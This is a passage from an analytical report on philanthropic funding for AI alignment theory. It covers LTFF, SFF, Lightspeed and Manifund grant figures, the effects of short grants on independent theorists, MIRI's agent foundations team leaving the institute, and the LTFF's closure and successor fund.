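The simplest method is proportional. If Open Philanthropy supplied a share s of the fund's income, then s × G dollars of a G-dollar theory grant count as Open Philanthropy's money. The result depends heavily on the choice of s.

| Basis for the share | s | Open Philanthropy's part of a $100,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Income in 2022 | 40–45% | $40,000–45,000 |
| Grants made in 2022 | 25–28% | $25,000–28,000 |
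| Matched donations in late 2023 | 67% | $67,000 |

The second row is lower because the LTFF granted about $4.6 million more in 2022 than it took in. If none of the reserves it drew on came from Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy supplied only 25–28% of the money granted that year. Wentworth's $180,000 grant in 2022 would contain between $45,000 and $81,000 of Open Philanthropy's money, depending on how its share is calculated.

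The marginal method compares the grants the LTFF made with those it would have made without Open Philanthropy's money. Suppose a fund has $10 million, $4 million of it from Open Philanthropy, and spends $1 million on theory. It ranks its grants by score and would cut the lowest-ranked $4 million if Open Philanthropy left.

| Position of the theory grants in the ranking | Proportional credit | Marginal credit |
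|---|---|---|
| All in the top $6 million | $400,000 | $0 |
| Spread evenly | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| All in the bottom $4 million | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The two methods agree only if the fund's managers rated theory about as highly as the other work they funded. Otherwise, the same contribution could have paid for all of the fund's theory grants or none of them.

The grants to Turner and Collman are a smaller example. If the LTFF had made both in a year when Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of its money, Open Philanthropy's proportional credit for the combined $255,000 would be $102,000. Without that money, the LTFF would probably still have made Turner's $220,000 grant, because Habryka rated it so highly, but it might not have made Collman's $35,000 grant, given Gleave's doubts. Open Philanthropy's credit on the marginal method would then be $35,000, about a third of its proportional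 credit. If the managers had ranked the two grants in the opposite order, its marginal credit would be $220,000.

The LTFF has published fictionalised versions of real borderline applications, which give some idea of what it would have cut. *The grant decision boundary* describes one for a six-month stipend for independent research that includes deception detection. Another is for about $25,000 to work on a language model that plays chess. Examples like these suggest that many marginal grants went to less established people doing experiments, and that well-known theorists were usually safer. But there are only a few examples, and an unknown theorist may have been just as marginal.

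A deep enough funding cut would also have threatened the grants that the managers rated most highly. In August 2023, EA Funds expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month from ordinary donors without Open Philanthropy's match, but thought the fund could usefully spend $1 million a month. A single $100,000 grant to a theorist would have used most of a month's budget.

The effect of Open Philanthropy's money also depends on how other donors would have reacted without it. If half of the $1.75 million in matched donations came only because of the match, the LTFF would have lost about $4.4 million without Open Philanthropy, not just $3.5 million. If another large donor had stepped in, it would have lost less. Outsiders can't calculate the marginal figure without the managers' scores and some knowledge of what donors would have done. The proportional figure is better for tracing where the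 money went, but it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy's support changed.

### Whether funding a fund endorses its grants

Open Philanthropy said it was not endorsing every grant, and Zabel wrote that people shouldn't necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement even of the funds themselves. The match was meant to amplify the judgement of outside donors, partly to guard against Open Philanthropy's own blind spots. She said the money would otherwise probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in its longtermist portfolio, which covers work on humanity's long-run future. Open Philanthropy filed all three awards under building a community of people concerned with that future, rather than under technical AI safety.

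In her LTFF reports, Bergal also warned that a grant from the fund did not raise an applicant's chance of getting one from Open Philanthropy, and that a rejection did not lower it. She worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund. If applicants could not infer Open Philanthropy's opinion from the fund's decisions, outsiders can presumably infer little about its opinion of a particular theorist from its donation to the fund.

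It is still reasonable to think the donations implied some approval. Open Philanthropy knew what kind of work it was funding, because its employee chaired the fund and the LTFF had published its reasons for supporting Kosoy's agenda in 2020, before any of the three awards. Open Philanthropy then renewed its support twice. It attached conditions to the match to keep the funds working much as they had before, and it could presumably have asked the LTFF not to spend the money on theory. Zabel also wrote that the funds had backed projects that Open Philanthropy often thought valuable but hadn't come across itself.

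Commenters on the fundraising appeal disagreed about what the match showed. Parikh took it as some evidence that Open Philanthropy valued the LTFF's grants above its other options. One reader thought it might be closer to a farewell gift, because the LTFF might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's standard for longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy had recently raised that standard so far that about half of its earlier longtermist grants would have failed it.

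Zabel explained the donations as a balance between encouraging other grantmakers and saving money for the projects that seemed best to Open Philanthropy. The donations show that Open Philanthropy trusted the LTFF's process enough to accept that some of the money would predictably go to alignment theory, but they don't show that it would have chosen to fund any of that work itself.

### Decline and closure

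The LTFF's grants peaked at about $12 million in 2022. It more usually gave $5–6 million a year, but its giving had fallen to $1.2 million by 2025. For 2026, Manifund finds 13 grants worth $0.69 million in EA Funds' public database, but 18 worth $1.52 million in EA Funds' payout chart.

In August 2026 the fund announced that it would close. Its lead gave three main reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but noted that other managers might see things differently.

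The first was that other funders had grown, and several now had large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers. The second was that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

The third was legal and administrative friction. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, could easily handle most of its grants. But the lead was often most excited about unusual ones, such as grants to individuals, to companies, or for work close to policy. These took disproportionate time and exposed the Centre to legal and reputational risk, and he found himself avoiding ideas that would be awkward for the Centre. He thought its caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

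This last reason is the most relevant to theorists, many of whom work alone and need individual funding. The growth of other funders helps them less, because a funder of technical safety research may have nobody who can judge a proof.

The statement suggests that the managers ran out of time and enthusiasm before the fund ran out of money. The fund still had about $3.7 million, three times what it gave away in 2025, so lack of money probably wasn't the main problem by the end. The statement also rejects the common view that AI safety mainly needs more hours of grant evaluation, and puts more weight on noticing important ideas others have missed. The lead thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that ability.

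About $2.8 million of the balance was for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million was for a successor fund. Because Habryka both managed LTFF grants and ran the Commons, his organisation waived its usual 5% fee, about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. One commenter replied that managers funding friends and former colleagues was a greater worry, but thought this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

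### The Transformative AI Fund

The LTFF's successor is the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds changed the name because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and it didn't want a new team to inherit a reputation the team hadn't earned. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, with the LTFF's former lead as an adviser.

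The new fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, including related fieldbuilding and forecasting. It may make a few grants on topics like digital sentience, but it covers biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Its grants are typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. Anyone can apply at any time, and individuals remain eligible. EA Funds is trying to reduce the friction that the previous fund complained about.

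Alignment theory falls within this scope, but the fund may be less welcoming to theorists than the LTFF was, for two reasons. First, EA Funds argues that AI safety will soon receive a lot of money and lacks organisations that can use it, so the fund especially wants to help founders. That priority doesn't cover a mathematician who wants a year to work on a theorem. Second, the fund has replaced part-time researchers with full-time grantmakers, who should answer applicants faster but may need outside advice on technical proposals. The LTFF's managers often needed such advice too, as Kosoy's grants show, but Habryka and Gleave knew the field well enough to disagree with Turner or find a gap in Collman's work.

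Kosoy's group spends about $200,000 per researcher-year. At that rate, the seed grant of roughly $1 million would pay for only about five years of one researcher's time, even if the fund spent all of it on theory. The fund is trying to raise several times more. By 1 November 2026 it had not published any grants, and its first quarterly report was due before the end of the year.

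## Living on short grants as an independent theorist

A theorist who lives on grants has a precarious income. How precarious it is depends on how long each grant lasts, how much notice the theorist gets before the money ends, how many funders might pay for the next period, and how likely they are to do so.

### Measuring precarity

Most LTFF grants for which Bergal and colleagues give a term last between three months and a year. Gergely Szucs received $70,000 in June 2022 for six months of surveying alignment research and starting to contribute to it. Turner's largest grant was for one year. Kosoy's second was for two years but covered only half her stipend. The fund gave Logan Smith, an interpretability researcher, $40,000 every six months for two years, so even someone whose work it liked presumably had to renew about three times. Theorists often plan much further ahead. The Mathematical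 Metaphysics Institute, one of SFF's 2025 grantees, has a project in mind that would take more than eight years.

A theorist who wants three months' notice of whether their funding will continue needs to apply at least three months plus the funder's decision time before the current money ends.

| Funder | Time to decide | Latest time to apply on a six-month grant | Latest time to apply on a one-year grant |
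|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days (median) | 2 months in | 8 months in |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks (stated) | about 1½ months in | about 7½ months in |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months (planned) | 1 month in | 7 months in |
| SFF, main round of 2026 | just over 5 months | 2 months before the grant starts | under 4 months in |

A theorist on a six-month grant has to ask for more money with at most two months of work to show. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants help, since applicants hear back about them within two weeks of the round's deadline, according to the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The LTFF was also fast by the standards of philanthropy; Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months.

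Of the 13 AI safety funders that Manifund profiles, six take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund. A theorist has fewer options than this, because BlueDot, a training organisation, mostly supports newcomers and new projects, and GTR only launched its fund in September 2026. SFF and the Commons also depend largely on Tallinn and Moskovitz, and BlueDot has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

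These funders could also all have less to give at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI companies. One commenter on Chen's questions guessed that there was at least a 10% chance of those companies losing most of their value within two years.

The chance of renewal is the hardest to measure, because the LTFF's acceptance rates don't separate renewals from first applications. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications, counting immediate rejections, between January 2022 and April 2023, and Zhang and colleagues report 19.3% for the following 11 months. Renewal applications probably succeed much more often. Kosoy, Wentworth, Turner and Collman all received several grants, though we know about them partly because they kept succeeding.

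A researcher who needs frequent renewals can easily lose funding, even when each renewal is likely. Someone on six-month grants needs three renewals to last two years. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all three is 0.8³, or 51%. Someone on one-year grants needs only one renewal, so their chance of lasting two years is 80%.

### A year on $100,000

Consider a single American theorist who receives $100,000 for one year and pays tax as a self-employed person.

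| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant | $100,000 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | −$14,000 |
| Income tax | −$13,000 |
| Health insurance | −$8,000 |
| Equipment, travel and workspace | −$5,000 |
| **Left to live on** | **$60,000** |

A self-employed person pays both the employee's and the employer's halves of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which together come to 15.3% of about 92% of earnings. The other deductions are round guesses, and the actual amounts vary a lot between states and families. A self-employed person also gets no paid leave or employer pension contribution.

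That leaves her $5,000 a month. If the next decision comes three months late, she will need $15,000 in savings to cover the months without income, unless she has lived on $4,000 a month from the start.

When Habryka set Turner's stipend, he thought self-employed researchers should get about 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs. By that rule, $100,000 equals a salary of roughly $71,000–83,000. His starting point for LTFF stipends was 30% below industry pay. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the field should accept much lower stipends, and lose some talented people, to survive funding shocks. Lower stipends might keep more projects going, but each researcher would find it harder to save for a gap between grants.

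Approval doesn't guarantee prompt payment, as Turner's $220,000 grant showed. Between May 2023 and March 2024 the LTFF recommended $6.29 million and paid out $5.36 million, 15% less. Some of the difference may be grants that people turned down or no longer needed. A funder occasionally withdraws after announcing a grant, as SFF did with Wentworth.

Reapplying also takes time away from research. If an application takes three working days and the fund accepts 19.3% of applications, applicants together spend about 16 working days for every grant it makes. That is about 14% of the working time a six-month grant pays for, 7% for a one-year grant and 3% for a two-year grant.

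Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, gives an extreme example, in which 300 people each spend a day applying for a fellowship that pays one year's salary. The applicants lose more research time than the fellowship buys. A real funding round may have come close to this. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. At CORAL's costs, $1 million buys about five researcher-years, or 1,150 working days. If the applicants spent two days each, they used up just as much time. (Most of them probably had lower costs than CORAL, which would make the comparison less bleak.)

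Shorter forms reduce this waste. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* describes an application with four required sections, which applicants can edit after submitting. The platform also imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so one proposal can reach several funders.

### How MIRI's theorists became independent

Some theorists were never employed by a research group, but others lost a secure position. MIRI had been one of the few places that paid people to work full-time on agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote "Embedded Agency" there, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

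MIRI's leaders gradually lost confidence in their own research. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that a separate research push MIRI had started in 2017 had largely failed. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, over the next two years the institute looked for better plans and supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. MIRI had earlier explained that none of its researchers' directions seemed promising enough to concentrate on, but that they were worth funding and MIRI was as good a host as any.

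That arrangement ended in June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team inside MIRI, but as AI advanced, they became more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor and funds restricted to the team's work, but decided against both.

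One reader of MIRI's newsletter was surprised that MIRI refused to act as sponsor, because it now wanted a halt to frontier AI development, and the point of a halt is to gain time for research like this. A MIRI staff member, who personally thought the work did more good than harm, replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

When Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the internal discussions that led to his team's closure, and then on grant applications and job hunting. For the sake of his sanity and happiness, he had mostly stopped worrying about money and gone back to research.

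Demski also opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a monthly sum. He would rather be paid by many people who valued his work than regularly justify it in applications. At $50 a month each, he would need 167 supporters to reach $100,000 a year. Commenters urged him to offer more expensive options, and someone promptly took one at $500, but he would need 17 supporters at that level to reach the same total. He didn't expect Patreon to become his main income.

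He planned to keep working on "tiling", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on much as before. His account doesn't support the worry that theorists choose topics to please funders, but it is only one account, and people who abandon a topic for money have little reason to say so.

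One attraction of independence for him was the chance to publish more. Some of MIRI's research had been secret, which he found demoralising, and he thought the secrecy had slowed the work by cutting off feedback. Publishing more would also give funders more to judge.

MIRI's change of direction affected Kosoy too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that her agenda, which MIRI used to fund, now had to continue without MIRI's support. A theorist with an employer writes fewer grant applications, but if the employer loses interest in the work, several people can lose their income in the same month.

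### Do short grants harm theory?

Mowshowitz argues that repeated fundraising distorts people's work. They have to worry about running out of money, plan around the next time they must justify themselves, and make their work easy for others to judge. At best this is a constant distraction, and it makes ambitious projects harder to choose. Anonymous donors pay him to write whatever he thinks best, with no pressure to secure the next grant, and he recommends similar unconditional support for others.

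Alignment researchers have not yet agreed on what their field's basic problems are. According to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a group that supports theorists, the only reliable way to produce clear results in a few months is to accept someone's existing formulation too early and solve problems within it. AFFINE also expects AI systems to become especially good at well-specified problems, which would leave people to find the right questions. If so, short grants push theorists towards the work for which they are becoming least necessary.

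The habit of producing visible results is hard to break. AFFINE told the participants in its first seminar that it wouldn't judge them on output, but at first they didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

Short grants also limit a funder's losses, end unproductive projects and leave more money for newcomers. A simple model shows when these advantages outweigh the harm. Suppose a good theory project needs three years at $100,000 a year, and only one project in five is good. At each renewal, the funder stops half of the hopeless projects but also mistakenly stops 20% of the good ones.

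| Length of each grant | Good projects that get all three years | Average spent on a hopeless project | Total cost per completed good project | The same, if mistakes fall to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 33% | $98,000 | $1.76M | $0.85M |
| One year | 64% | $175,000 | $1.48M | $1.09M |
| Three years | 100% | $300,000 | $1.50M | $1.50M |

Six-month grants waste the least money on hopeless projects, but at the higher error rate they are the most expensive way to get a good project finished, because the funder abandons two-thirds of the good ones partway through. If the funder rarely makes that mistake, six-month grants are easily the cheapest. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the value of partial results and the chance that another funder steps in. But it shows that the argument depends mostly on whether a funder can recognise a good project before it is finished.

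That is often difficult for theory, as the LTFF's managers found with Kosoy and Collman. So there is a fairly strong case against giving established theorists six-month grants, but a much weaker one for preferring three-year grants to one-year grants. The two cost about the same in the model, and one-year grants leave the funder freer to change its mind.

The best reason to keep some grants short is that a funder can then support more newcomers. The LTFF made 141 grants averaging $38,000 from its $5.36 million. At $300,000 each, it could have supported only about 18 people. Szucs, for example, received a six-month grant, and by the end of 2023 he had a job working on Kosoy's agenda. Wentworth also began with a small grant.

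MIRI's history suggests that theorists need more than time. Its researchers had years of relative security, and its leaders still concluded that the work was unlikely to succeed soon enough. They may have been wrong, but even with long-term funding, somebody has to decide when to stop.

The best-known evidence on grant length comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared similarly accomplished scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the US National Institutes of Health. Howard Hughes funded scientists for about five years at a time and tolerated early failure, while the NIH gave shorter grants for more closely defined projects. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, but grant length may not explain the difference, because they also had more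 freedom to change direction. They already had strong records when they were chosen, so the result is more relevant to Kosoy or Demski than to someone trying theory for the first time.

### Hosts for theorists

Fiscal sponsors are the most common form of help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the charity Ashgro as the recipient of its 2025 grants for CORAL, AFFINE and half of the Eisenstat Research Program, and the Good Forever Foundation as the recipient of its grant for Payor. But a sponsor doesn't promise to pay anyone after the grant runs out.

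MIRI sponsors the other half of Eisenstat's grant, so it now provides one theorist's programme with much the same arrangement that it decided against for its own team in 2024.

Former members of that team hoped for a proper institutional home. An adviser who was helping them find one had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision but later came to agree with the decision. A separate organisation could raise its own money, set its own agenda, and appeal to donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics. But the team hadn't agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so the adviser expected to start with an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

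AFFINE took on part of that role and applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It got relatively little, and a commenter on MIRI's newsletter later wrote that individuals would probably have to keep applying separately. In 2025, SFF recommended that AFFINE receive $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design, the work of agent-foundations researcher Johannes Mayer. If the $165,000 was for the former MIRI researchers, it would pay for fewer than two of them for a year at $100,000 each.

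AFFINE has since put much of its effort into teaching. Its first seminar brought thirty people to Hostačov, near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* set a minimum budget of $179,520, or about $6,000 per participant. With more money, AFFINE wanted to add a year-long fellowship for about ten of the most promising people. At $100,000 per person, the fellowship would cost $1 million, four times what SFF recommended for AFFINE in 2025. It was still a plan when AFFINE scheduled a second seminar for January. A $10,000 donation through Manifund went towards preparing AFFINE's events.

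Iliad, which describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, offers a three-week introductory course with a $5,000 allowance for travel and housing, and selects participants by their estimated mathematical strength (*Announcing*, 2026). For the autumn, it added three groups of fellows, each with 11 weeks of full funding and a mentor (Iliad, 2026). SFF recommended at most $179,000 for Iliad in 2026, mostly as a matching pledge. That would cover less than two researcher-years at $100,000 each, so Iliad presumably has other funders.

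Most of this support lasts only weeks. PIBBSS describes a six-week residency in which mathematicians develop a research proposal, which Iliad then helps them submit to outside funders. That is useful to a professor who wants to move into alignment, but an independent theorist still has to apply to the same funders as before. Iliad also has a rolling call for research projects, open to individuals without a conventional academic background. It doesn't publish the size of its grants, so applicants can't tell whether one would support them for a year.

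Small institutes come closest to offering theorists a job, but they also depend on short grants. CORAL spends about $400,000 a year, so SFF's $140,000 in 2025 covered roughly four months. Eisenstat's programme had two researchers and was recommended for $593,000, enough for about a year and a half at CORAL's rate of spending. Mowshowitz, who wanted both to continue, noted that even Eisenstat's funding would last only a limited time.

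## How much small funders spend on alignment theory

From 2023 to 2025, small funders spent a little over $1 million a year on alignment theory by a strict definition, and about three times as much by a broad one. Most of the gap comes from a few organisations that combine theory with other work.

### What counts as theory

A grant goes on the strict list if the recipient's main output at the time was alignment theory, rather than experiments, policy or other research. The broad list also includes grants to recipients that did some alignment theory alongside a lot of other work, and to those whose main output is unclear from the public record. Each grant counts in full or not at all, because funders rarely say how a recipient should divide general support.

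Five organisations are hard to classify:

- **Timaeus** starts from singular learning theory, which is mathematics, but applies it to real neural networks. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* places its agenda among interpretability work. It belongs on the broad list.
- **PIBBSS** supports researchers in many fields. A donor who gave it $25,000 wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that it mainly supports "blue sky" or basic research. But the same post also counts interpretability and model evaluations as basic research, so "basic" doesn't mean theoretical. Broad list.
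- **The ACS research group** (Alignment of Complex Systems) studies how many AI systems and people might interact. The *Shallow Review* names it under game-theoretic work on multiple AIs, but also connects it to research comparing AI systems with human learners. Broad list.
- **Topos Institute** works on category theory, a very general branch of mathematics. Some of this may help describe an AI's goals in a way that would still apply if the AI ran on a different kind of computer, but category theory has many other uses. Broad list.
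- **MIRI** goes on neither list after mid-2024, when its agent foundations team left and it concentrated on policy and communication.

Whether to count MIRI affects the estimate most. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for it in 2025, almost as much as for everyone on the strict list combined, so including MIRI because of its reputation would nearly double the strict estimate.

### SFF's 2025 round

The table applies the rule to the 2025 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The percentages are shares of the round's $34.33 million.

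| Recipient | Recommended | Of which matching pledge | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $0 | Condensation, a theory of concepts |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $0 | Natural abstractions |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $0 | Natural abstractions |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $0 | Agents that modify themselves |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | $0 | Agent foundations |
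| CORAL | $140,000 | $0 | The learning-theoretic agenda |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | $0 | Johannes Mayer's research |
| **Strict list** | **$1,667,000 (4.9%)** | **$0** | |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | Support for researchers from many fields |
| ACS research group | $706,000 | $306,000 | Interactions between AIs and people |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 | How networks develop during training |
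| Topos Institute | $220,000 | $20,000 | Category theory |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | $70,000 | Conceptual work in an area close to Topos's |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $85,000 | $0 | Long-term foundational research |
| ALTER | $82,000 | $22,000 | Policy, prizes and some support for theory |
| **Broad list** | **$4,178,000 (12.2%)** | **$1,618,000** | |

The Eisenstat Research Program accounts for more than a third of the strict list, and PIBBSS accounts for 40% of what the broad list adds.

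Two recipients in SFF's table are too obscure to classify, and SFF gives the purpose of each grant only as "general support". SFF recommended $338,000 for Missing Measures through Lightcone Infrastructure, which also received the money for Wentworth and Lorell, and $564,000 for Medronho through Ashgro, which sponsors CORAL. These shared sponsors are only weak evidence that the two recipients do theory, because both sponsors also handle projects unrelated to it, so neither recipient is on either list. If both do theory, the strict share would rise to 7.5% and the broad share to 14.8%.

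A broader definition of theory could also include the Center on Long-Term Risk ($200,000), the Meaning Alignment Institute ($149,000) and Modeling Cooperation ($66,000). All three do conceptual work, but much of it concerns strategy, conflict or the nature of human values. Together they would add 1.2 percentage points.

SFF also published what its evaluators would have done with more money, which helps show whether a small share means that theorists went short or had enough. Under the evaluators' funding curves, another $15 million would have included at most about $100,000 (0.7%) for recipients on the strict list and up to $1.3 million for those on the broad list, mostly Timaeus, Topos, ALTER and ACS. The true figures may be slightly higher because SFF left out small top-ups. Still, the evaluators seem to have thought that the strict-list theorists who applied already had most of the money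 they could use well, though they didn't assess theorists who never applied.

### Other SFF rounds and Lightspeed Grants

The strict list was much shorter a year earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes only two grantees that belong on it, Eisenstat ($103,000) and the Alignment Research Center ($197,000), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks' behaviour. Their combined $300,000 was 1.6% of the $19.01 million round.

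The broad list for 2024 adds:

- Timaeus, $343,000
- Topos Institute, $213,000
- AGI Inherent Non-Safety, $135,000
- Simplex, which studies the structure of networks' internal representations, $74,000
- ACS, $64,000
- Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, $53,000

This brings the total to $1,182,000, or 6.2%. "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" also has no description, but its name suggests an argument that highly capable AI can't be made safe. Such an argument would count as conceptual alignment research, even if its conclusion is discouraging.

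SFF's strict spending therefore rose more than fivefold in a year, while its whole round grew by about 80%. Different evaluators may explain part of this. The Main Track recommended nothing for Eisenstat in 2024 and $251,000 in 2025, when two of its six evaluators were MIRI leaders. But Wentworth, Lorell, Payor and CORAL don't appear in the 2024 table, and they may not have applied. Either way, a single year is a poor guide to what SFF normally spends on theory.

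Lightspeed Grants gave theory a larger share in 2023 than SFF did in any of these rounds. Its strict list consists of Orthogonal ($493,000), Payor ($266,000) and Jha's agent foundations research ($100,400), which together make $859,400, or 8.9% of Lightspeed's $9.62 million. The broad list adds $962,400:

| Lightspeed grant | Amount | Why it isn't on the strict list |
|---|---|---|
| ALTER | $339,900 | General support, though probably mostly for the learning-theoretic agenda |
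| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | Vague label |
| ACS | $231,500 | Mixed work |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 | Same field as Timaeus |
| Fox Agency Research | $32,500 | Vague label |
| Timaeus | $29,400 | Mixed work |
| Agency Foundations Hackathon | $9,000 | An event, with little public detail |

The broad total is about $1.82 million, or 18.9%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran its own $9.16 million round at the same time. It reports no recommendations in that round for anyone on the strict list. Recommendations for the broad list total $648,000, mostly for Timaeus ($426,000) and PIBBSS ($186,000). SFF's evaluators may have thought Lightspeed had already covered the theorists.

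Grants to three recipients give a minimum for 2026. Dovetail's $1,019,000 belongs on the strict list and is 1.6% of the $63.13 million main round. Adding Iliad's $179,000 and all of the $851,000 that SFF recommended through MIRI for AI Impacts and Eisenstat brings the total to $2.05 million, or 3.2%. This total overstates what the three received for theory, because AI Impacts studies the future of AI rather than alignment, but other theorists may have received grants in the same round.

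### The LTFF and Manifund

The LTFF's public descriptions are too brief to classify most of its grants. The low figures below include only grants to theorists whose work is well documented, namely Wentworth, Kosoy, Collman and Turner (early mathematical projects only). The high figures assume that the LTFF gave theory 12% of its money, the broad share in SFF's 2025 round. This is an extrapolation, and the true figure could be higher.

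| Year | LTFF grants in total | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.3M | $0.13M | $0.16M |
| 2021 | $4.7M (from late 2020) | $0.10M | $0.56M |
| 2022 | about $12M | $0.18M | $1.44M |
| 2023 | $5.4M (May 2023 to March 2024) | $0.30M | $0.65M |
| 2024 | about $5.5M (a typical year) | none traced | $0.66M |
| 2025 | $1.2M | none traced | $0.14M |

The 2020 figures suggest that the 12% assumption is plausible, since two grants alone, to Kosoy and Turner, made up 10% of that year's total. In 2022 the fund was about nine times larger, but the low figure includes only one of its grants, Wentworth's $180,000. The fund surely supported other theoretical work that year, possibly including Szucs's.

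Manifund's regrantors gave between $10,500 and $154,000 to alignment theory in 2023, and between $120,000 and $189,000 in the 2025 cycle. Between those two periods they gave it at most $460,000, which is their total minus the four large grants that clearly went to other work. These figures exclude other donors on Manifund's site.

### Yearly totals

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
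| SFF | $0–0.65M (second half only) | $0.30–1.18M | $1.67–4.18M |
| Lightspeed Grants | $0.86–1.82M | – | – |
| LTFF | $0.30–0.65M | $0–0.66M | $0–0.14M |
| Manifund regrantors | $0.01–0.15M | $0–0.46M | $0.12–0.19M |
| **Total** | **$1.2–3.3M** | **$0.3–2.3M** | **$1.8–4.5M** |

The largest omission is SFF's first round of 2023, which distributed $21 million. If theory received 5–12% of it, as in 2025, that would add $1–2.5 million and make 2023 a better year for theorists than 2025. SFF's earlier rounds are also missing. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations* puts SFF's funding up to 2025 at $152 million, and the three rounds counted here account for a little under half of that.

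According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. These grants don't appear in the tables for each round, so any for theory would be additional.

The low total for 2024 is probably an underestimate, because it is based on only two SFF grants. But theorists' income from small funders clearly varied a lot from year to year. This makes short grants riskier than they look, because a theorist may need a renewal in a bad year such as 2024.

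### How errors change the total

The 2025 round is the best test of the estimate because SFF published the most detail about it. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as published.

| Change | Strict list | Broad list |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.67M | $4.18M |
| 15% of the recommended money is never paid | $1.42M | $3.55M |
| Recipients meet none of their matching pledges | $1.67M | $2.56M |
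| Recipients keep Speculation Grants that exceeded the recommendation | $1.68M | $4.34M |
| Someone wrongly adds every Speculation Grant on top | $2.30M | $5.28M |
| Mixed organisations spend only half their money on theory | $1.67M | $2.92M |
| MIRI counts as theory | $3.27M | $5.79M |

The 15% comes from the LTFF, which paid out that much less than it recommended in the year to March 2024. SFF warns that some of its recommendations may never become grants but doesn't give a rate.

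None of the recipients on the strict list had a matching pledge, so the pledges don't affect its total. The broad list's total would fall by 39% if none of the pledges were collected. The six organisations with pledges had to raise about $1.58 million from other donors to collect them in full. PIBBSS needed $994,000 of this. ACS had chosen a better rate, $1.50 for every dollar raised, so it needed only $204,000 to collect its $306,000. The last deadline passed on 30 September 2026, but SFF's announcement doesn't record which organisations met theirs.

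Speculation Grants are easy to count twice. SFF awarded the strict recipients $630,000 in these grants before making its final recommendations, which included all but $8,000 of that money. Adding the grants to the recommendations would overstate the strict total by more than a third. Counting only the recommendations would miss grant money above the recommended amount, mainly for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. Over two rounds, SFF's evaluators recommended $138,000 for the institute, but its Speculation Grants totaled $495,000.

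Grants from one fund to another have little effect on the estimate, because the estimate includes money only when it reaches a theorist or a research group. For example, SFF's theory total excludes the $564,000 it recommended for the LTFF in late 2023, and any of that money the LTFF passed on to Kosoy or Wentworth appears once, under the LTFF. Money passed between funds is counted twice in the overall grant totals used to calculate theory's share. In 2024, SFF recommended about $1.14 million for other grantmakers (the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund), but removing this from the round's total raises the strict share only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

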